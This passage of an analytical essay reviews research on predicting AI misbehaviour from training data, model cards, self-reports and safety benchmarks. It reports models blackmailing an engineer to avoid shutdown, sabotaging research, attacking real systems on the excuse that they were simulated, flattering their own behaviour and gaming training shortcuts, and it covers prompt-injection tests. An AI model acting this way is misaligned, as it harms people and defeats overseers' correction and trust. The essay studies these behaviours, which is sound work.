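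The method requires the model, the data and a list of traits to check. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that persona vectors are stable. Vectors taken early in the pretraining of an open model, OLMo-3-7B, could still push the finished assistant towards the same traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which audited open models with persona vectors, leaves open whether its results carry over to other models.

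Activations can also mislead. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, 53 of 56 student models trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about equally large whether the teacher loved something, merely thought about it or hated it, yet students of a teacher that hated crimson named it as their favourite only 3% of the time. A monitor based on this shift would raise the same alarm whether the teacher loved or hated crimson.

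Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that needs no list of traits. Before fine-tuning the model, they ran it over the training examples, recorded its activations at the last word fragment of each, and averaged them. They then scaled the average and added it to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The model behaved somewhat as if it had learned from the data, and they used its answers as the forecast. For Qwen3-14B, this took about 450 seconds of computing time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

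One experiment used four datasets built to instil a hidden preference, with any visible reference to it screened out. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o both predicted a preference rate of zero for every dataset. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Hidden preference | Before training | After training | Forecast | Multiplicative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
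| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 1.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | 4.5 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | 24 |

Two of the four forecasts came close. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but did not predict that the change would be nearly total, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the New York rate, to 0.8%, so something about fine-tuning itself seems to have overwhelmed the hidden preference. The forecasts ranked the four changes, from largest increase to largest decrease, in the same order as the outcomes, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The researchers also tried a range of scaling factors and reported the best result, which a forecaster could not do without seeing the outcome.

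The forecasts were worse for safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of attack prompts. The team trained it on four datasets, two of harmless instructions and two of code, and the rate rose in all four cases, as forecast. But the forecasts were off by 4.0 percentage points on average, compared with 4.2 for assuming no change. They also predicted that both instruction datasets would raise the rate more than either code dataset, when the code datasets raised it more. Secure code raised it slightly more than insecure code did.

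Forecasts of ordinary task performance have been far more accurate. For *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one Qwen model more than 1,300 times and learned which features of a dataset and of a short trial run predicted high scores. In 370 held-out runs, 95.1% of forecasts fell within three percentage points of the true score. Their approach resembles empirically keyed biodata in hiring, but nobody has a comparable collection of models with known rates of misbehaviour in real use.

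Some of the uncertainty also comes from the test questions. Zhang and colleagues used the activations that each question produced before fine-tuning to try to predict how badly a misaligned model would answer it. Even with full access to the model, they could explain only 20% to 50% of the variation, though that could help a tester choose which questions to ask.

### Stories about AI in pretraining

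Fine-tuning experiments use thousands of examples, but pretraining data runs to billions or trillions of word fragments, so the rest of the data could easily outweigh any one topic. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the team removed text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

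The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. They had written synthetic documents to match only some of the scenarios, to test whether the effect would spread to the rest. The table gives the rate of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
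| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped more than removing bad ones. The effect spread to scenarios that the documents did not cover, and much of it remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training data included documents about well-behaved AI chose badly in 9% of the matched scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

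After identical post-training, the model whose pretraining data included documents about badly behaved AI behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harm could persist. So even an outsider who knew that 1% of a model's data described treacherous AI couldn't predict whether it made the final model better or worse without also knowing when the data was used and what training followed.

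These were small models, far behind the leading ones, and the team could afford to train each only once. A choice between two written options also shows which action the model predicts an AI would take, but it does not directly measure what the model itself would do with real tools. The team reports that its good examples did not protect models against emergent misalignment.

### What filtering removes

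Developers also leave out data to keep a model from learning something dangerous, and an outsider might reasonably expect a model trained without hacking data to be bad at hacking. This reasoning seems sound for factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of pretraining data. The resulting models scored no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and they kept their general knowledge.

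Filtering had a much smaller effect on hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in October 2026. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training because anyone would be able to download the model and nobody could recall it. It also trained a version with that material left in, which allows an unusually clean comparison for a commercial model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the version trained on the material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released model solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

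The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept five-sixths of the uncut version's improvement over K3. Moonshot's launch page for Kimi K3.1 Pro describes it as K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. Breaking software draws on many of the same abilities as writing and repairing it, so a model can probably learn most of the skill from harmless programming. Biological facts are harder to reconstruct from other subjects. A customer told only "we removed cyberattack data" would probably have expected the released model to be far worse at hacking than it is.

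Moonshot's test measures only capability, and the removal of hacking material doesn't settle how often the model would attack without permission.

### Two datasets with the same good behaviour

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on training data meant to improve a model's conduct. The experiments started from the known finding that, in fictional tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Its average rate of such behavior across the three tests was 22%.

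The team first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant met similar temptations and resisted every time. The rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new transcripts while instructing the assistant to weigh its values openly, and removed the instruction before training. In these, the assistant still resisted every time but usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best of these datasets lowered the rate to about 3%. Judged only by the assistant's actions, the two datasets would have looked equally good.

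A third dataset of only 3 million tokens did about as well as the best of the larger ones. In it, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas and was never tempted itself. The model trained on it also did better on a broader audit. The quality of the answers had a large effect on misconduct. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the last step of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, and roughly 1% when the team included it. A disclosure form would probably list both versions as synthetic conversations of the same size and origin.

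The researchers also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories of admirable AI. This lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The result agrees with that of Tice and colleagues, but comes from larger models and a test that is closer to real work, though still fictional.

The study also shows how a training record can help someone interpret a test score. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A customer who saw only the score would have overestimated how well Sonnet 4.5 behaved, and one sentence about the training would have warned them. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment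 harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

### Anthropic's search of the Mythos 5 record

Experiments change the training data and look for the effect. In September 2026, Anthropic published an attempt to work backward from a behavior to its cause, after its model Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity test. The company wanted to know where the model had acquired what it calls biased reasoning, a habit of interpreting evidence selectively to justify its actions. Its researchers had the training data, saved intermediate versions of the model and transcripts of its attempts at training tasks, but they did not find a single root cause.

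They first built 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had an AI grader score the severity from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. They also used classifiers to search the reinforcement learning transcripts for milder forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. In certain computer-use tasks, they searched for reckless or dishonest acts that the model excused on the grounds that the setting was only a simulation. The table compares the rates from these searches, measured late in training, with the later test scores.

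| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Acts excused as simulated | Mean severity in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 0.089% | between 4.5 and 5.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2.1% | 0.081% | 2.4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 0.14% | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 0.21% | 1.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 0.022% | 1.6 |

Ranking these five models by either column of the table would have led to serious mistakes in predicting their test scores. Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of mild biased reasoning but one of the worst test scores, while Opus 5 had the highest rates in training on both measures but one of the best test scores. Mythos 5 had stood out more early in training, when it excused its acts as simulated in 0.65% of episodes in the computer-use tasks. But that rate fell as training went on, and we would expect it to rise if the training had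 rewarded the habit.

In the experiment with the clearest result, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of *alignment environments*. These are exercises that teach a model where to stop, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for admitting failure. The saved version had a mean severity of 5.2. After retraining it scored about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This is one pair of training runs, scored on a test that Anthropic designed after it knew what to look for. But the retrained and released versions were identical until the retraining began, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence than the differences between models in the table.

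Before release, Anthropic had faced a similar choice between two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one with a few early alignment environments. It trained the other without them and added a new penalty for unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests of the time, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the environments was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

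### Why the full record explained so little

Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before the attack. A developer could use a training record to answer a practically unlimited number of questions, but it can only answer the ones it thinks to ask. The behaviour that looked most relevant, excusing an act as simulated, was also rare, appearing in about one in 4,000 of all Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes.

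A second difficulty is that the reasoning was often correct in training, because the websites in those exercises really were simulated. Anthropic suggests that this experience may have inclined its models to assume a simulation whenever they were unsure. If so, the habit looks fairly harmless in the training transcripts and becomes dangerous only on the real internet, where the assumption is false. Searching the transcripts for errors would not reveal the habit, because the assumption was true during training.

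Comparing models did not isolate a cause either, because Anthropic had changed many things between one model and the next. Five models with different mixtures of training tasks are also a very small sample. Retraining from a saved version avoids the problem of many simultaneous changes, but it takes a lot of computing and tests only causes someone already suspects.

The rate of biased reasoning in training didn't predict conduct in these five models. Nobody knew what caused that rate, but a forecast doesn't need an explanation, so it could still have been predictive. The developer could measure the rate, but an outsider with a summary would have had only the names and sizes of the data sources, which aren't enough to calculate it.

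Outsiders can learn more if the developer publishes the data and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Tice and colleagues released their models and documents, so other researchers can repeat and vary the experiment, though only on models much less capable than the leading ones. For a closed model, it would probably be more useful to know which models wrote the synthetic data, which tests the training exercises resembled, and what happened when the developer trained a version without some of the data than to have a longer list of sources. If Anthropic had announced at release that it had dropped its alignment environments and seen a small decline in test results, customers would have had a reason for caution, but neither they nor Anthropic could have estimated how often Mythos 5 would misbehave.

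## Surveys of model cards and of what models say about themselves

A customer who cannot see how a developer trained a model can usually read its model card. According to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026), Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 to standardise model documentation, including a statement of each model's intended uses. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the 2019 template covered ethical considerations but had no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments.

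Developers of leading models now write at length about safety. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that compares 28 cards from nine labs, puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a model whose weights anyone can download, has about 40 pages on safety. These pages cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, loss of control, child safety and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They also include tests by two outside companies, Gray Swan and Irregular. On average, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

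Model cards cover different topics depending on the developer. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety sections, including tests for deception and flattery. Anthropic's gave the most detail on the whole system and described investigations of reward hacking. xAI's concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, while Meta's emphasised its model's environmental footprint, among other things. A customer comparing deception rates across developers may therefore find that some cards give no similar figure.

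System cards are supposed to describe the deployed system as well as the model. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most describe only the model and leave out access controls, isolation, logging and limits on use. This is a serious gap for forecasters because a single standing instruction more than halved unwanted outcomes for three of the four OpenAI models in the office test.

A model card's completeness and its test results are separate predictors. Surveys of model cards score completeness, and a developer that publishes a deception rate of 40% has documented deception as fully as one that publishes 1%. The surveys don't measure whether the benchmark results in the cards predict other behaviour.

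### What the surveys counted

The best-known survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. A developer meets one of these indicators if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at launch, even if the results were alarming.

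The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to interpret a benchmark score.

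The average was 58 in 2024, but the drop overstates how much more secretive companies became. The team rewrote the indicators, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says that several became harder to satisfy. The team also added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. Part of the decline is real, because a few companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

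Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the survey. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the index team had to collect itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed products instead of companies. They chose 30 widely used *agents* (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) and looked for public information on 45 points about each, without testing the agents. They sent each company its entry and allowed four weeks for corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries.

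Eight of the 45 points concern safety, which makes 240 safety fields across all the agents. The team found nothing for 135 of these (56%), while about 8% of the other fields were empty. The developers of 25 agents had published no internal safety results, and the team found no information on outside testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had their own system card. These counts leave out documents about the underlying model, so an agent with empty fields may still run on a model with a long system card. But a card for the model alone doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

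Mamirov and colleagues examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Over 90% described the model's architecture, and about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The team then scored the public documentation of 50 models on a scale that gives 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each item was detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Documenting deceptive behaviour was worth 4 points per model, or 200 across the 50 models. They lost 148 of those points, the most for any item. They also lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 of 200 on child safety.

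xAI scored about 80% on this measure, among the highest of any developer, but tied for last place in the Transparency Index. The Atlas gives heavy weight to refusals and dangerous uses, which xAI's documents covered in some detail, whereas the Index gives about a third of its points to resources such as data and computing power and another third to what happens after release. Errors by the language models used as judges may also have contributed to the difference. Either way, "well documented" is not yet a single property that can be correlated with behaviour.

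Test results usually come with too little information for anyone to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked them for a few basic settings, such as how much randomness the tester allowed in the answers and how long an answer could be. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider reported on the same model and benchmark, the developers supplied none of the settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

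Missing settings matter because scores vary between testers. Of the 181 measurements that several organisations had reported, 94 differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues note that their completeness score does not measure rigour; a developer could document every setting of a badly designed test.

Another survey shows that the completeness of a model's documentation can have little to do with the model itself. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the EU AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42. The Swiss model Apertus 70B, whose developers designed it with the Act in mind, came first with 38. Eight models tied for third place with 31, including Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which is about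 a hundred times as large. These two differ so much in what they can do that they are unlikely to behave alike.

### Whether better-documented models are safer

Nobody appears to have tested whether models with fuller documentation behave better after release. The predictive validity of documentation scores is therefore unknown, and could be high, zero or even negative. Years of education, by comparison, are known to have low predictive validity in hiring.

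*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) has some of the data needed to test whether disclosure predicts behaviour. It compares ten models on seven indicators, including flattery, privacy, transparency and resistance to attack. But its "composite safety" score combines behaviour with disclosure, so it would correlate with disclosure partly by construction. The indicators also come from tests with different procedures, and 13 of the 70 values are estimates.

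In the AI Agent Index, Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and an agent from Moonshot each had information in only one. Staufer and colleagues list both Claude Code and Manus among eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. This is very weak evidence against a link between safety disclosure and incidents, because popular products attract more security researchers and press. An obscure agent could fail often without anyone recording it.

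A proper study would need each model's number of incidents per million uses, but companies rarely publish usage figures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes inconsistent structures and incompatible fields in public incident databases, which make it hard to link a reported harm to a feature of the model or a decision about its release.

The small number of developers is another limit. With 13 companies, a correlation must exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If disclosure predicted safety as well as structured interviews predict job performance (a correlation of 0.42), a study of those 13 companies would probably miss the relationship. With 30 agents, the threshold falls to about 0.36, but several of those agents run on the same few models, so they are not independent.

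### Disclosure as a sign of care

Disclosure may still be a sign of a careful developer. A company must run tests before it can publish detailed results, and running them gives it a chance to find and fix problems. Publishing is also riskier for a careless company, because outsiders can catch its mistakes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that when developers publish their case for a model's safety, others can see how they justified releasing it.

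Blank fields could also be informative if customers assumed the worst about them. Developers with good results would then publish them, those with middling results would follow so as not to look like the worst, and eventually only developers with something to hide would publish nothing. But more than half of the safety fields in the Agent Index are blank for 30 of the most popular agents, so customers evidently don't penalize developers much for leaving fields blank.

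The main objection is that developers choose what to disclose. A company can run several tests and publish only the flattering results, or pick the setting in which its model does best. Nine of the 30 agents have published capability scores but often lack safety results. Staufer and colleagues see this as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish general principles and only selected evidence.

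*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that documentation improves safety when teams use it to work out problems during development, but does little when someone fills it in afterwards just to meet a requirement. The paper draws on experience in fields from corporate law to monetary policy, where organisations have learned to satisfy the letter of transparency rules. Readers of a finished model card usually can't tell whether it was used during development or only filled in afterwards.

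The leading companies may also be too similar for disclosure to distinguish them. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finished in the exact middle of the Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, their scores mostly reflect the same judgment about reputation.

In my view, a disclosure is a more believable signal when it makes the company look bad. OpenAI reported that Sol attacked a forbidden target in more than half of its runs, which a company that wanted only to look good would have left out. Even if the length of a disclosure doesn't help predict failures, its content can, since system cards have sometimes described milder forms of failures that later occurred in real use.

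### What the law requires

Developers first published test results in model cards voluntarily, but the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some disclosure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, so OpenAI filled in the summary form for GPT-6 Astra. These developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on their models.

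California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, likewise requires a published safety framework. Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

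None of these laws appears to require a developer to forecast how often a released model will misbehave. Almost any later record would be consistent with an assessment that a risk is "low". A checkable forecast would specify the behaviour, the set of cases, the period and the rate. For example, a developer might predict that its model will delete files without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 coding tasks during its first month. The incident reports could eventually provide some of the data needed to check forecasts, but they count only severe events, and without a forecast nobody can tell whether ten such events are more than the developer expected.

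Proposals for better model cards would only partly help predict how a model behaves in use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist where developers would record how a model behaved under realistic misuse and whether they tested it again after further training, but it makes quantitative safety evidence optional. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* proposes that outsiders test a card's claims. It calls a claim "prompt-testable" if someone can write prompts whose answers would count as evidence for or against it. The claim that a model refuses to write malware is prompt-testable, but the claim that the company monitors for abuse is not. Such tests could expose a false claim soon after release, but they would measure the model's answers to a tester's prompts, not how often it behaves that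 way in production traffic.

### Asking the model

Users can also ask the model itself how it would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how accurate the answers are, using nine evaluations that cover demographic bias, knowledge, giving in to pressure from users, cheating for points, lying, misuse of tools, and blackmail and similar acts. The study had twelve model entries, from six labs. Three leading models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear twice, once with reasoning on and once without.

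Each evaluation has a set of *conditions*, and the researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour in each one. In the test of giving in to pressure, each condition is an academic subject. The model answers multiple-choice questions, the user insists on a different option, and the rate is the share of correct answers the model then abandons. A forecasting method has to predict the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, calculated for each model and then averaged. Blandfort and Pawar chose the wording of their questions on one set of conditions and made the final comparison once, on conditions they had held back.

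Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 0% for every subject when asked how often it would give in, so its answers could not show on which subjects it would give in more often. When it saw the exact test questions first, its predictions correlated 0.20 with its behaviour. Averaging the other models' measured rates, without asking Llama anything, produced a forecast that correlated 0.37.

The table gives the averages over all the evaluations each method covered.

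| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, given its measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same measured rates | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
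| The model, about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates | 0.53 |

More information improved the forecasts, but asking a model about itself did not. Questions about AI agents in general worked at least as well as questions about the model itself, and a model's answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as closely as its own (0.25 against 0.27). The most likely explanation is that models have learned from text how AI assistants tend to behave and give much the same description whichever model they are asked about. Situational judgement tests used in hiring suggest that people's forecasts of their own conduct may have a similar weakness.

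Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below the rate for AI agents in general. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, but the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest difference in their favor. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that people should not be reassured when a model says it would not do something.

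The 0.53 is based on actual measurements from the same test, which provide far more information than a model has when it answers a question about itself. The researchers do not treat this figure as a standard that self-prediction must meet. The method also has limited practical use, because a developer that can run the test on other models can normally run it on the new one too.

Because the correlation compares situations rather than models, a forecaster can learn from it which subjects make a model give in more often, but not which model gives in most. Predicting each model's rate from the average of the others would rank the models in reverse order. For example, if three models misbehave in 10%, 20% and 30% of cases, the forecasts would be 25%, 20% and 15%. A buyer choosing between models, or a regulator looking for the dangerous one, needs measurements of each model.

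Models also resemble each other much more in some behaviours than in others. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to one model as 1 − (*r*/*c*)², where *r* is the correlation with the other models' average and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For cheating to gain points, the share is about 10%, so the other models are an excellent guide. The share is about 97% in a test where the model acts as an airline's service agent and a customer presses it to break company policy. In that test, the other models' average correlated −0.09 with behaviour, which matters because misconduct can do the most direct damage when models work with real tools.

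The researchers also based forecasts on how models behaved instead of what they said about themselves. They had a model write new scenarios similar to the test, ran each model through them and used the observed rates as the forecast. This method took the most resources and had an average correlation of only 0.14. It did much better on the scenarios about blackmail, leaking secrets and letting someone die, where its correlation of 0.56 was the best result of any method. Evidently, even observing a model's behaviour in a trial that looks similar to the real task can fail to predict its pattern of behaviour.

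All of these figures measure behaviour in public tests. In the blackmail scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never misbehaved in 24 conditions with 20 runs each, so the researchers dropped those results because there was no variation to predict. They could not tell whether the models were safe in such situations or had recognised a well-known test.

Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions of their own behaviour by fine-tuning them on records of it. The models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their improved answers partly described how they had behaved before it.

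## Studies that compare benchmark scores with other behaviour

A benchmark records what a model does, so it avoids the main weakness of asking the model about itself. Researchers have examined safety benchmarks mostly by comparing them with one another, and the results give little reason to treat any single score as a measure of how safe a model is overall. Researchers know much less about whether a particular score predicts a particular failure, because almost nobody has compared scores with what models did after release.

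### How responses become a score

Many safety benchmarks consist of a set of prompts, such as requests for help with fraud, and a scorer that classifies each response as safe or unsafe. The scorer is often a second language model with a written rubric. The benchmark score is the share of responses marked unsafe, or a similar average.

The share of responses that a benchmark counts as unsafe can depend heavily on its scorer's threshold. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, studied five benchmarks that all take their categories of harm from AI providers' usage policies. They ran every set of prompts on 13 open models and scored every response with all five scorers. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, flagged 97% of the responses to its own benchmark's prompts. Of those same responses, a scorer that looks for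 anything ethically concerning flagged about 35%, and one that requires specific harmful details flagged 12%.

Researchers can check a benchmark score in three ways. They can see whether it agrees with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity), whether it measures something other than general ability (discriminant validity), and whether it predicts behaviour in use (predictive validity). The second check matters because a safety test that only ranks models by general ability adds no information to a mathematics score. Nearly all published studies make only the first two checks.

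### Tests of the same thing

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They grouped these by what each was supposed to measure and calculated rank correlations within each group. Models ranked fairly consistently across tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

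Benchmarks ranked the models more similarly when they shared a scoring method than when they shared a subject. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked the models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests in which a language model grades free text. Tests of racial and gender bias from the same benchmark also agreed with each other more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks did. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several tendencies that need not occur together.

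Results for agents are similar. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when rankings show no overall agreement and 1 when they are identical. *W* was 0.10, and unrelated rankings would agree at least that well 94% of the time.

A low *W* also limits how well the benchmarks can, on average, predict any one outcome. The average rank correlation between the benchmarks' rankings and any single ordering of the 12 models, such as their true order of safety in use, cannot exceed √*W*, which is about 0.32 here. One benchmark could still be an excellent predictor if the others were poor ones, but the scores alone would not be enough to identify it. The limit applies only when all the benchmarks are compared with the same outcome, so a test of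 hidden instructions and a test of harmful requests could each predict its own kind of failure well.

How closely the benchmarks agree also depends on the kind of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked their 13 models separately for each category of harm and compared the rankings across benchmarks.

| Category of harm | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
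| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A model's rank on fraud carries over reasonably well from one benchmark to another, more so than its rank on privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the responses that divided the scorers most and found many borderline cases, such as an explanation of how data breaches expose people that gives no usable steps. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others look for instructions that someone could follow.

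The crossed design also let the researchers compare the effects of changing the scorer and changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 0.155 across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across prompt sets with the scorer fixed. However, changing the scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the comparison suggestive. They did not separate the effect of the judging model from that of its rubric or threshold.

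The choice of benchmark had the least effect on the rankings of the safest and least safe models. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. By contrast, the rank of a model fine-tuned for finance varied across nine of the 13 places. A customer could rely on almost any of these tests to identify a model with no safeguards, but not to choose between two ordinary models.

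### The audit of four agent benchmarks

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (July 2026), Wang, Han and colleagues examined whether four well-known safety scores are interchangeable for a developer who uses a single score to choose a model for an agent. They ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge has a model read records of other agents' actions and judge whether they were unsafe. The other three require the model to act itself. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test its resistance to prompt injection, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

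R-Judge's headline measure turned out to be easy to satisfy. The measure, F1, combines precision (*P*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (*R*, the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it a recall of 1, a precision of 0.527 and an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results had a lower F1, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was only 0.702. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

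Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them differently. The table shows scores for four of the models, with their ranks out of 18 in brackets. Higher scores mean safer behaviour. For R-Judge, the table gives the share of harmless records that the model judged safe.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
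| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.86 (4th) | 0.76 (12th) | 0.61 (8th) |
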